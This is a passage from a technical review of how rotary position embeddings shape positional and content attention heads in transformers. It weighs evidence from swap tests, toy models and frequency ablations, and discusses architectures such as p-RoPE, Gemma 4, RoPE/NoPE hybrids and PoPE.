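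The existence of a construction is weak evidence that a trained model uses it. A NoPE model could build a previous-token head from keys that contain the number 1,000,000, but we wouldn't expect to find such keys in a trained network. Even if a model does use a construction, it doesn't necessarily need it, because it may have been able to learn another.

Some measurements of trained models aren't evidence for or against any of the three claims. In *Beyond Position*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) split the attention patterns of several RoPE models into frequencies and found 60 to 80% of the power in the lowest band. But these are the frequencies at which attention varies along the text, not those at which RoPE rotates its pairs. For example, a perfect previous-token head attends to a single token, so its attention pattern is a single spike, which contains all frequencies equally whatever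 parts of the network produce it.

### Positional and content attention, defined

A test for a positional construction needs a definition of positional behaviour that doesn't depend on how an attention pattern looks. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define it by shuffling the keys. (They call content heads "symbolic".)

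For a given head and text, let $\lambda(k,p)$ be the logit that the last token's query would give token $k$'s key vector if that vector were at position $p$. The actual logits are $\lambda(j,j)$, since each token is at its own position. The head acts positionally on this text if $\lambda(k,p)$ doesn't depend on $k$, so that shuffling the key vectors leaves the logit at every position unchanged. It acts on content if $\lambda(k,p)$ doesn't depend on $p$, so that each logit moves with its key vector.

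A head that does both must give every earlier token the same logit. The exclusion theorem extends this to heads that only come close. If $j$ and $k$ are independent random picks from the earlier tokens, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le \mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda(k,j)-\lambda(j,j))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda(k,k)-\lambda(k,j))^2\big].$$

The left side is the variance of the real logits. The first term on the right is zero for a purely positional head, and the second is zero for a pure content head. If both terms are small, the logits are nearly equal and the attention is nearly uniform.

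The proof uses the fact that the variance is half the average squared difference between two randomly chosen logits, $\lambda(j,j)$ and $\lambda(k,k)$. We can get from the first to the second in two steps, by putting token $k$'s key at position $j$ and then moving it to position $k$. The two terms measure these steps, and the bound follows from the inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2+2y^2$.

Some heads are neither of the theorem's two kinds. For example, Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe, so its logits depend on both content and position.

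The definition also concerns key vectors, not words. A NoPE head applies no positional encoding in its dot product, so by this definition every NoPE head acts on content, even one in the second layer that attends to the previous token by reading positions that the first layer wrote into the residual stream. The definition doesn't cover how earlier layers produced the vectors a head receives.

### Swapping lines in a prompt

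A long text can be shuffled in too many ways to try them all, so Urrutia and colleagues estimate the two kinds of behaviour by swapping pairs of lines. Their prompts contain 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red" and end with a question about one person. They choose nine evenly spaced lines, swap two at a time, and record how much attention the head gives to each location, averaged over the tokens in the line.

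Suppose the two locations get average weights of $(a, b)$ before the swap and $(a', b')$ afterwards. The positional score is the cosine similarity between $(a', b')$ and $(a, b)$. The content score is the cosine similarity between $(a', b')$ and $(b, a)$, where $(b, a)$ is the result we would expect if attention moved with the lines. The final scores are averages over many swaps, with more weight on pairs of lines that received very different amounts of attention.

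A head can have fairly high content and positional scores without attending uniformly. A pure content head has a content score of 1, but its positional score is $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is still 0.8 when one line gets twice as much attention as the other. It falls to about 0.2 only when the ratio is ten to one.

In Gemma 2 2B, the early layers contain mostly positional heads and the late layers mostly content heads. Positional and content scores are negatively correlated across heads, as the theorem suggests. But a head's scores depend on the text. When the question is about the first line, most heads act on content, and this balance gradually reverses as the researchers ask about later lines.

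They also scored each RoPE pair separately, as if it were a small head. The slowest pairs had high content scores, and moderately fast pairs had high positional scores. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both, which they interpret as uniform attention. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5 and 1.5 billion), and conclude that frequency and behaviour correspond closely in all the heads.

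Scoring pairs individually can also explain why a head is mixed. The first head in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has high scores of both kinds. Most of its norm is in the slowest pairs, which act on content, but some is in intermediate pairs, which act positionally.

### Are the fastest pairs positional or uniform?

The result for the fastest pairs seems to contradict Barbero and colleagues, who found Gemma 7B's positional heads by looking for large norms at those frequencies. Averaging over whole lines could be enough to cause this disagreement.

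A line such as "Alice likes the color Red" has about six tokens, counting the line break. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token, so it almost completes a turn within the line. Its high and low values nearly cancel, and their average over six tokens is never more than 5% of the wave's height. For a pair that rotates by 0.1 radians per token, the average can reach 98% of the height.

If the fastest pair's contribution depends only on position, its positional score is 1. But every line gets almost the same average attention, so swapping the two averages hardly changes them, and the content score is also close to 1. The researchers read this result as uniform attention, although the attention within each line may vary a great deal.

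The choice of lines also makes short-range heads hard to detect. Attention is measured from the last token of the prompt, and the token before it belongs to the answer's opening words, not to any of the 256 lines. A perfect previous-token head would put nearly all its attention on that earlier token. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so the scores would reflect only the small remainder that falls on the nine lines.

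Most heads in Gemma 7B have very small norms in the fast pairs, so these pairs contribute logits near zero. Softmax turns equal logits into equal weights, so some fast pairs probably do give uniform attention. Repeating the test with single tokens instead of lines, and with targets close to the reading token, could distinguish these heads from positional ones.

### What happens when a head has only one frequency?

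The scores show which frequencies go with which behaviour, but not whether a head needs those frequencies to produce it. To test this, Urrutia and colleagues trained Transformers with one layer, one head and a single RoPE pair, whose frequency they fixed before training. Each text had 32 tokens and a final query.

In the index task, the query is a number and the model must output the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, each token combines a symbol with a number, and the model must find the token that contains the queried symbol. The partial induction task is the same except that the symbol may occur more than once, and the model must return its last occurrence.

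The index task has a simple positional solution in which all keys are the same vector, and the query for position $p$ is that vector rotated to line up with the key at $p$. The logit for position $j$ is then $\cos(\theta(p-j))$, where $\theta$ is the pair's frequency. If $\theta$ is more than one full turn divided by the length of the text, several positions can get nearly the same top score. If it is much less, neighbouring positions are hard to tell apart. Retrieval has an equally simple content solution, which uses one direction per symbol and no rotation.

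The paper proves that neither kind of head can do the other's task. Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the output of a head that acts purely on content, so the head can't identify the symbol at position 7, which does change. A purely positional head continues to favour the same position after the wanted token has moved. The second proof requires the head's output to go straight to the answer. The paper gives an artificial counterexample without this condition, in which an MLP works out the answer from the attention weights.

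The training results were consistent with these constructions. Models learned the index task with the faster frequencies and retrieval with the slower ones, and using the wrong frequency lowered accuracy on either task. During training on the index task, the keys clustered around one direction while the queries spread out according to the requested position, as in the hand-built solution. The first head in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B shows a similar arrangement in one of its positional pairs.

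Errors depended on where the answer was. When the frequency was too slow for the index task, accuracy was lowest in the middle of the text, where a position has close competitors on both sides instead of only one, as at the ends. When the frequency was too fast for retrieval, accuracy was highest in the middle. The paper compares the first pattern with "lost in the middle", the finding that language models often miss facts in the middle of a long prompt. But finding a fact is closer to retrieval, for which the theory predicts the opposite pattern.

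Partial induction needs both kinds of information, and a model with one pair couldn't solve it. Two pairs are enough. The first doesn't rotate and matches the symbol, while the second rotates slowly and favours later tokens:

$$\text{logit}_j = u_j \cdot u_n + \cos(\theta_2 (n-j)).$$

Here $u_j$ is a unit vector for the symbol in token $j$, and $n$ is the position of the query. The preference for later tokens must not outweigh a match, so with 16 symbols spaced evenly around a circle, the second pair can turn by at most a sixteenth of a circle over the whole text. One layer is enough for this task because each token contains the symbol and its number, so no earlier head has to store a predecessor.

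These experiments are causal in the sense that the researchers chose the frequency and observed its effect on accuracy. They are evidence of what training can find when a head has one or two pairs, but not of which pairs a large model uses when each head has 64 or 128. They also tested no frequency above 0.19 radians per token. About two dozen of the 128 pairs in Gemma 7B rotate faster than that, including those its previous-token head uses, so the experiments can't settle the disagreement about the fastest frequencies.

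The index task itself favours intermediate frequencies, because a single pair has to identify any of 32 positions and so can't make more than one turn over the text. A previous-token head can use faster pairs because it has several, which together rule out false matches.

### Following the construction through a 12-layer model

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) moved to a deeper model with 12 layers and one head per layer, so they could follow what every head does. They trained it separately on two tasks that require up to four steps.

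In the number task, the text begins with eight letters, followed by eight numbers and a final number as the query. Each number is how many places to jump back, and the model must follow the jumps until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair. The second letter of a pair is the first letter of the next pair in the chain, and the model follows this chain to a pair that contains a number.

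The researchers inspected attention patterns on texts that the model solved correctly. In the number task, each number attends to the token it points to and copies that token if it is a letter. After the first layer, numbers that point directly to a letter hold that letter. In the next layer, numbers that point to those numbers can copy the letter too, and so on, until it reaches the query. The remaining heads attend to their own token and pass the answer on.

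A four-step problem needs four such layers, and the frequencies fit this account. The average frequency, weighted by each pair's contribution, is between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers of the number model and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it is about 0.01 or less in every layer after the first.

The fastest pairs carry position in this model, as Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B. The 2026 study swaps single tokens instead of whole lines, and its targets are only a few tokens away. This supports the view that the earlier result for the fastest pairs came at least partly from line averages and distant targets.

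The heads that pass the answer on are diagonal heads, but they seem to find their own token by content. They use slow pairs, which is better evidence for this than their content scores. Those scores are weak evidence because they are computed by moving only the tokens before the reading token, and these heads attend mainly to the reading token itself. Gemma 7B's diagonal heads use the fastest pairs, so the two models can produce the same pattern in different ways.

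The order in which the model learned also fits the account. In the number task, it learned one-step problems first, then two-, three- and four-step problems, as more positional heads appeared. In the letter task, it learned all four kinds at almost the same time, when the last necessary content head appeared in layer 11 (counting from zero). Both scores began high in every layer because a network with random weights attends almost uniformly.

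To compare the number model with the construction, the researchers plotted the second layer's queries and keys in the RoPE pair that contributes most. In the construction, all keys equal one vector $v$, and the query for a jump of $m$ places is $v$ rotated by $-m\theta$, so the logit is highest exactly $m$ places back. In the trained model, the keys also all point in roughly one direction, and the queries fan out according to the number.

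The resemblance was judged by eye, without measuring how well the angles fit. Under the construction, the queries for any two consecutive numbers, such as 3 and 4, should be one frequency apart, which is about 0.87 radians in this pair of dimensions. Jonasson's measurement of angles in Phi-1 is a more demanding test, because a head could have aligned keys and spread-out queries without the right spacing.

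### How well do the two constructions work on longer texts?

A construction can also make predictions about errors. The 2026 study calls the gap between the highest and second-highest logit the discrepancy. If this gap is close to zero, the head can't reliably select its target. For one RoPE pair and vectors of length 1, the paper gives upper bounds for texts of $n$ tokens:

$$\Delta_{\text{index}}(n) \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{retrieval}}(n) \le 1-\cos(\omega-n\theta).$$

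Here $\omega$ is the angle between the directions for neighbouring letters, or $2\pi/8$ for an alphabet of eight.

The term $2\pi^2/n^2$ comes from a counting argument. When a circle is divided into $n$ equal arcs, at least two of the $n+1$ angles $0, \theta, 2\theta, \dots, n\theta$ must fall in the same arc. The number of steps between those two angles brings the rotation back to within $2\pi/n$ of where it started, so a token that many places from the target gets almost the same logit. In the retrieval construction, rotation over a long distance can make one letter look like its neighbour.

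With the frequencies that the paper takes from its trained models, 0.8 for indexing and 0.0027 for retrieval, the bounds at $n = 100$ are

$$\frac{2\pi^2}{100^2} \approx 0.002 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{8}-0.27\right) \approx 0.13.$$

Longer queries and keys can enlarge these gaps. A margin of 4.6 gives the target 99 times its closest competitor's attention. If the gaps equalled the bounds, reaching that margin would take queries and keys with lengths of about 6 in the retrieval head and about 48 in the index head. The real index gap can be smaller than its bound, because 55 steps of 0.8 radians come almost exactly to seven full turns.

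The researchers then tested the trained models on longer texts, which they made by adding tokens before the part that contains the answer. The added tokens left the steps to the answer unchanged. On the letter task, the model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, which the paper gives as 53 times the original length. On the number task, it hardly generalised.

The theory predicts this order, but the letter model does much better than its construction. With the paper's values, the guarantee for the retrieval construction ends at about 145 tokens. The bound reaches zero at about 290 tokens, where a token that begins with the neighbouring letter can match the query perfectly. A head with only this pair should make mistakes well before 850 tokens. The trained heads may combine several pairs or use slower ones, which a weighted average frequency would not show.

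For the number task, the bound also assumes that the head uses one pair, although each head in the 12-layer model has 64. As with the previous-token head, extra pairs can remove the coincidences that occur with a single pair. Extending the counting argument to four pairs of equal length gives a bound of about 7.9 at $n = 100$. The largest gap that four such pairs could produce is 8, so the bound hardly restricts the head.

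The number model may therefore have failed because of its training. Its training texts were only 17 tokens long, so nothing in training penalized false matches 30 or 50 places away. Positional heads can work on long texts: the short-range heads that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B concentrate attention at a fixed distance in texts of 6,000 tokens. Training the same 12-layer model on longer texts would show how much of the difference between the tasks remains.

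Longer texts also dilute attention on both tasks, because more wrong tokens receive some of it. The discrepancy doesn't include this effect, because it compares the target with only one competitor.

### Can tests on closed models help?

The 2026 study also gave one-step versions of the tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The prompts explained the rules and included examples. The models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

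| Sequence length | GPT 5.4: number | GPT 5.4: letter | GPT 5.5: number | GPT 5.5: letter | Sonnet 3.7: number | Sonnet 3.7: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 92 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

All three models find a matching letter much more reliably than they count back a given number of places. That agrees with the theory but is very little evidence that the models use these constructions. The models' internals aren't public, so outside researchers can't examine the attention heads or even confirm that the models use RoPE.

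There are more ordinary explanations. Counting back 80 items is difficult without intermediate steps, and the model must count items that may not correspond to single tokens. A longer sequence also allows larger numbers in the question, whereas the letter task requires the same kind of match at every length. In the 12-layer model, the distance to the answer didn't grow in this way.

The theory also doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT 5.5 answered only 55% of the number questions correctly at length 12, compared with 98% for the older GPT 5.4. The discrepancy bounds give no reason for such a difference on so short a text. The difference probably has more to do with how OpenAI trained the models to follow instructions or to work without reasoning.

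The researchers' choice of models also favoured the letter task. They kept only models that scored at least 85% on it at length 16, and set no such requirement for the number task. This excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They also excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which wrote out their reasoning on longer sequences despite the instructions.

### Removing frequencies from chosen heads

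Open models allow a more direct test. If a head relies on certain frequencies, disabling them in that head should impair its function more than disabling others. Cheng and colleagues tried this on heads that attend at a fixed short distance and found that stopping the rotation of fast pairs impaired them most.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) applied a similar test to retrieval heads, which copy a fact from far back in the text. The model had to find a random passphrase in a long passage from a book. When Bayram switched off the 87 heads identified as retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Switching off 87 randomly chosen heads had no effect.

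Bayram then left the heads in place and set only some of their dimensions to zero. Removing the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing 32 random dimensions lowered it to 98%. Removing the slowest dimensions from other heads in the same layers had no effect. The direction of the result was the same in five models, including Gemma 2 and Mistral, although several of these tests used only one random seed.

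The control with other heads improves on the earlier masking experiments by Chiang and Yogatama because it shows that the damage depends on which heads lose the slow dimensions. Random dimensions are a weaker control because they usually have smaller norms than the slow ones. Bayram also ranked dimensions by the size of their query weights and concluded that frequency, unlike this ranking, predicts the damage. But setting a dimension to zero removes both its content and its rotation, so the result can't show that the dimension is useful because it rotates slowly.

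A test of the previous-token construction should leave as much of the head intact as possible and change only the one-step rotation. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, comes close to this. For a distance $\Delta$, one RoPE pair contributes

$$A\cos(g\Delta+\varphi) = A\cos\varphi\cos(g\Delta) - A\sin\varphi\sin(g\Delta),$$

where $A$ is the product of the query and key lengths in that pair. The second term is the only one that distinguishes a step forward from a step back. Li removes it from every pair in a chosen head and keeps the first.

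In the ideal previous-token head, $\varphi = -g$, so each pair contributes $A\cos(g(\Delta-1))$, which peaks one token back. Removing the second term leaves $A\cos g\cos(g\Delta)$, which peaks at distance zero. The previous-token head should then become a diagonal head, and any induction head that depends on it should stop working.

Li chose a previous-token head in advance in each of three RoPE models, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3 8B, and the change eliminated induction in all three. This is stronger evidence that the models use the construction than a bright line in the attention pattern or large norms in the fast pairs, because the construction explains why this particular change should eliminate induction. A shift in the head's attention from the previous token to the current one would confirm the explanation more specifically than the loss of induction, which many kinds of damage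 could cause.

The result doesn't establish the whole construction, because a head with variable queries and keys could depend on the same sine terms. To test whether constant vectors are enough, one could replace each of the head's queries with the average query and each of its keys with the average key, then measure how much induction remains. This would test whether the proposed construction can reproduce the head's behavior in the trained model, whereas removing a component tests whether the head needs it.

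Ablations can also miss a component that a model normally uses. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models and measured how much of each model's advantage on repeated random text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%, and was less than 5% in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. Other heads evidently compensate. Bayram likewise found no effect when the intervention covered too few of the retrieval heads. Li's changes to single heads may have had a larger effect because several induction heads can depend on the same previous-token head.

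A model's weights give some evidence of how it builds its previous-token heads. Li measured how much each head's $W_Q^T W_K$ acts like a rotation, using the size of the imaginary parts of its eigenvalues, and ranked all the heads in seven models. In the three RoPE models, the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads was between the 79th and 89th percentile. In GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, which have learned position vectors, and in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, it was between the 14th and 26th. The two groups don't overlap, but with only seven models the p-value can't be lower than 0.029.

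In intermediate versions of Pythia, this trace appeared at the same time as previous-token attention. Li then trained small two-layer models with penalties against particular solutions. One penalty pushed $W_Q^T W_K$ towards symmetry, and another suppressed the sine terms. The penalized models all still learned induction, but significantly later than models without a penalty. With learned position vectors, the symmetry penalty made induction take 2.9 times as long to learn. So a head in a trained RoPE model can depend entirely on its sine terms, even though training could have found a solution without them.

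## Have these explanations led to better architectures?

If the slow pairs mainly match content, a model shouldn't need to rotate them. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models in which the slowest pairs stay still. In their method, $p$-RoPE, only the fastest fraction $p$ of a head's $d/2$ pairs rotates:

$$g_k = \begin{cases} \text{base}^{-2(k-1)/d} & \text{if } k \le p\,d/2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

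With $p = 1$ this is ordinary RoPE, and with $p = 0$ it is NoPE. For values in between, a head can use its rotating pairs for positional attention and its unrotated pairs for content. An unrotated pair contributes the same amount to the logit at every distance, so moving a matching token further away can't turn the match into a mismatch, as it eventually does under Theorem 6.1. In a longer text, however, the match has to outweigh more tokens in the softmax.

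Partial RoPE, which is older than $p$-RoPE, also leaves some pairs unrotated, but it spreads the remaining frequencies over the whole original range. Barbero and colleagues say they didn't know of such methods when they wrote their paper. In a Gemma head with 128 pairs and $p = 0.75$, both methods rotate 96 pairs. Over 8,192 tokens, the slowest of these makes 1.4 turns with $p$-RoPE but turns only 52 degrees with partial RoPE, so a head with partial RoPE has some very slow pairs as well as unrotated ones.

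Raising the base keeps every pair rotating but slows down all except the first. Over 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns by 50 degrees with a base of 10,000, but by about one degree with a base of 500,000. According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey of published designs, the developers of Llama 3 chose 500,000 to improve support for long texts.

### A small gain on short texts

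Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch, some on English Wikipedia and others on FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. Each model trained for 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text.

| Variant | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
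| 0.75-RoPE (slowest quarter still) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter still | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial RoPE, 75% of pairs | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| 0.25-RoPE | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

0.75-RoPE has the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but it beats ordinary RoPE by only 0.0007 on FlanV2. The results don't include the variation in perplexity between runs. As a rough comparison, when Karypis and colleagues trained a 217-million-parameter model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.001 to 0.002 nats. The gain from 0.75-RoPE is 0.0048 nats on Wikipedia, which is probably more than chance, and a negligible 0.0001 nats on FlanV2. Not rotating the fastest quarter also beats ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia, but only by 0.0008 nats, which may well be chance.

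Comparing the two variants that leave a quarter of the pairs unrotated is more informative, because they differ only in which quarter. Removing rotation from the slow pairs is better than removing it from the fast ones by 0.004 nats on each dataset. This supports the idea that the slow rotations are the ones to remove.

The experiment gives less support to the other half of the explanation, that positional heads need the fast pairs. When the fastest quarter of the pairs don't rotate, the fastest remaining pair turns by 0.1 radians per token. In the construction for a previous-token head, the gap in attention score between the target and its neighbours is about 92 times smaller with this pair than with the usual fastest pair, for vectors of the same length. Yet perplexity barely changes on Wikipedia and rises by only 0.4% on FlanV2. The models must have found other ways to build their positional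 heads, or could do without many of them.

The test also provides little evidence about long texts. Of the 32 pairs that 0.75-RoPE stops rotating, 28 wouldn't complete a turn within 8,192 tokens anyway. Most distances in the Wikipedia data are probably much shorter than that. The dataset's 6.7 million articles take up 19.9 gibibytes, or about 3,200 bytes each, which is probably less than a thousand tokens. Across a thousand tokens, none of the 32 pairs would turn by more than 57 degrees. The results therefore show that a model can do without the slow rotations, but not that removing them helps it find facts far back in a text. Barbero and colleagues expect such a benefit but lacked the computing resources to test it.

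Stopping too many pairs from rotating does some harm. In 0.25-RoPE, the slowest pair that still rotates completes a turn every 58 tokens, so no pair can give a steadily changing signal of distance over a long passage. Even so, this variant closes 83% of the gap between NoPE and RoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2.

### Do larger tests agree?

Karypis and colleagues compared 0.75-RoPE with ordinary RoPE at five model sizes from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens. 0.75-RoPE did slightly better at every size except the smallest. But if the two methods were equally good, 0.75-RoPE would still do better at four or more of the five sizes almost 20% of the time, and its gain at 217 million parameters was only 0.0006 nats, less than the variation between seeds.

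At that size they also trained a model with learned frequencies, and then trained another from scratch with those frequencies fixed. The second model achieved about 64% of the first's improvement in perplexity, while 0.75-RoPE achieved only 10%. Most of the benefit of better frequencies must therefore come from something other than stopping the slowest quarter. One candidate is the slow pair that came to dominate the logits and penalise distant tokens. In models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, that pair takes about 4,500 tokens to complete a turn. The slowest pair that 0.75-RoPE keeps in those models takes about 4,700, so the method happens to keep a similar frequency. If the ratio of turn length to text length were the same for Gemma's 8,192 tokens, the best slow positional pair would take about 18,000 tokens, and 0.75-RoPE would stop it. The best value of $p$ therefore probably depends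 on the length of the training texts.

Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, varied the rotated share of each head's dimensions from zero to 100%. They used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of web text. Every model that rotated at least 10% of its dimensions reached nearly the same loss as full RoPE. In the 64-dimensional heads of the smaller Llama-style model, 10% is about three pairs. Models that rotated one pair or none (NoPE) had a higher loss.

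We would expect that difference between one pair and three if positional heads matter, since a single fast pair produces false matches further back. But the difference doesn't show that positional heads were the reason, and Khan and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. They trained their models on at most 8,192 tokens per text, and the 10% setting began to fall slightly behind at the longer lengths.

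In these experiments, NoPE also caused the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia architecture to rise suddenly after tens of billions of tokens and never recover, whatever the random seed. Rotating even one pair of dimensions prevented this. Normalising the queries and keys also prevented it, but the model still ended with a higher loss than the RoPE models.

Developers have not settled on what fraction of each head's dimensions to rotate. Khan and colleagues list 25% for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, 40% for Phi-2, 50% for Nemotron-4 340B and GLM-4.5, and 100% for Llama and most Qwen models. Qwen3-Next went down to 25%, and its developers claim that this helps it handle longer texts, but that doesn't explain what the heads do differently. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) cites DeepSeek's 2024 report, among others, for the finding that models keep their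 quality when only half of each head's dimensions rotate.

### Why Gemma 4 uses p-RoPE

Google adopted $p$-RoPE by name in Gemma 4, a family of open models released in 2026. The largest has 31 billion parameters and 60 layers. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, fifty of these are local layers, in which a token can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, and ten are global layers, which cover the whole context of 256,000 tokens. The local layers use ordinary RoPE with a base of 10,000, and the global layers use 0.25-RoPE with a base of 1,000,000. The code follows the definition of Barbero and colleagues. According to *gemma4 rope*, a page in the documentation of vLLM, a program for running such models, the frequencies are spaced over the whole head and the remaining pairs have a frequency of zero.

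The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives memory as the reason. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which becomes very large for long texts. In most Gemma 4 models, the global layers use the same vectors for keys and values. The report claims that this, together with $p$-RoPE, makes the cache for those layers up to 37.5% smaller. The number makes sense because RoPE rotates keys but not values. With full rotation, the cache would need two versions of each vector. If only a quarter of the coordinates rotate, the other three quarters are identical in both versions, so the cache holds 1.25 vectors per token instead of 2, a saving of 37.5%.

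Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, likewise presents $p$-RoPE as a way to save memory. The explanation in terms of heads comes from a newsletter by Grootendorst, who works at Google DeepMind. He writes that models use the slow pairs for meaning, that rotating these pairs adds noise, and that over long texts the rotation can misalign tokens that should match. Barbero and colleagues reason the same way, but Grootendorst gives no experiment that tests this explanation in Gemma 4.

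On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, Gemma 4 31B scores 96.4% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 66.0% for Gemma 3 27B. These scores don't isolate the effect of $p$-RoPE, because the two models differ in many other ways, including the sharing of keys and values and a new mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The technical report's architecture description and evaluation don't compare $p$-RoPE with full rotation in an otherwise identical model.

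Gemma 4 uses $p = 0.25$ only in its global layers, which are one in every six. The same value raised perplexity in the experiment with Gemma 2B, but there every layer used it. In Gemma 4, the other five layers keep all their rotations, so they can implement previous-token heads whose output the global layers can use. Every rotating pair in a global layer completes a turn in less than 200 tokens, so these layers get almost no long-range position from RoPE. The other three quarters of their pairs don't rotate and can match content at any distance. With full rotation and the same base, only about the slowest tenth of pairs would turn by less than a radian over the whole context.

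### Leaving whole layers without rotation

Other designs give positional and content heads separate layers. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* describes RNoPE, a 2025 design by Yang and colleagues that alternates RoPE layers with NoPE layers and limits the RoPE layers to a window of recent tokens. RNoPE retrieves information from very long texts much better, and it influenced Meta's Llama 4. The paper also cites a study by Chen and Yan, who found that RoPE contributes most in early layers.

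This division suits the way individual heads are constructed. A previous-token head attends only to the token before the current one, so it works just as well when limited to a window of recent tokens. An induction head needs to search the whole text, but it can search by content alone if earlier layers have already stored each token's predecessor. It would then work in a NoPE layer, where no rotation interferes with the match.

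*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) tested such hybrids under controlled conditions. The models had 376 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, in texts of about 4,000 tokens. Models with three RoPE layers for each NoPE layer had a lower loss than models with RoPE throughout, even at the training length. For longer texts, the researchers limited the RoPE layers to about the most recent 4,000 tokens and scaled up the NoPE logits as the text grew, which keeps attention from spreading over the extra tokens. This worked much better than slowing RoPE's rotation.

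They also mixed the two kinds of head within a layer. Three RoPE heads for each NoPE head usually gave the best results, and increasing the share of NoPE heads made the models worse on longer texts. According to their analysis, the few NoPE heads attend to the relevant tokens more often but spread their attention widely, while the RoPE heads concentrate their attention more and reduce noise. This comes closer to a head-level explanation than a benchmark score does, though it describes what the heads do and not how their queries and keys produce this behavior.

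Liu and colleagues then applied the idea to linear attention. A gate makes its running memory fade, so they treated it as another form of attention with a positional bias and limited it to a window as well. Hybrids with this change found a single hidden fact with 100% accuracy in texts 16 times as long as those in training. The explanation was useful here because it led to a change in a mechanism that has no rotations. However, retrieving one fact is an easy test, and the ranking of designs also depended on training. Hybrids with ordinary windowed attention did best on unfamiliar lengths, but fell behind those with linear attention after both were trained on texts of 32,000 tokens.

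Many released models now leave rotary position embeddings (RoPE) out of some layers. Liu and colleagues give Jamba and Kimi-K3 as examples, whose full-attention layers have no RoPE. DroPE goes further and removes RoPE from all layers late in training.

### Separating content from position

$p$-RoPE separates content from position by assigning them different pairs of dimensions. Each rotating pair still mixes content and position, because it contributes a wave $\cos(g_k\Delta + \varphi_k)$ whose phase $\varphi_k$ depends on both tokens. Changing a token can therefore change the distance at which the head attends to it most strongly.

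Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove this dependence. Their encoding, PoPE, gives each of the $d$ coordinates its own frequency and computes the logit as

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{d} \mu(q_{ic})\,\mu(k_{jc})\cos(g_c\Delta - \delta_c), \qquad \mu(x) = \ln(1+e^x).$$

The function $\mu$ is always positive, so the tokens determine only the size of each wave. The model learns the phase $\delta_c$ in training and uses the same one for all tokens. A head can still attend to the previous token if its queries and keys are constant and $\delta_c = g_c$ in every coordinate, up to a whole number of turns.

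They tested PoPE on a task where the model must find a given character in a string and name the character a certain number of places to its left or right. The model got 95% right with PoPE and 11% with RoPE. The researchers presume that PoPE does better because its heads can match content and position separately, but the scores alone can't confirm this. On ordinary web text the difference is much smaller. The table gives perplexities for the full encoding and for versions without some of its parts.

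| Parameters | RoPE | PoPE | PoPE without $\delta_c$ | PoPE with ReLU for $\mu$ | PoPE without $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 | 21.42 | 21.55 | 21.57 |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 | 18.57 | 18.90 | 18.93 |
| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 | – | – | – |

The gain increases with model size, from 0.010 to 0.026 nats, and is larger than that of $p$-RoPE on Wikipedia. The version without $\mu$ allows negative numbers, which reverse a wave and so let content change its phase again. Its poor result fits the explanation. The ReLU result fits less well. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so content still can't change the phase, yet the gain disappears completely, possibly because ReLU passes no gradient for negative inputs, which can make training harder. But keeping content out of the phase is evidently not enough for PoPE to beat RoPE.

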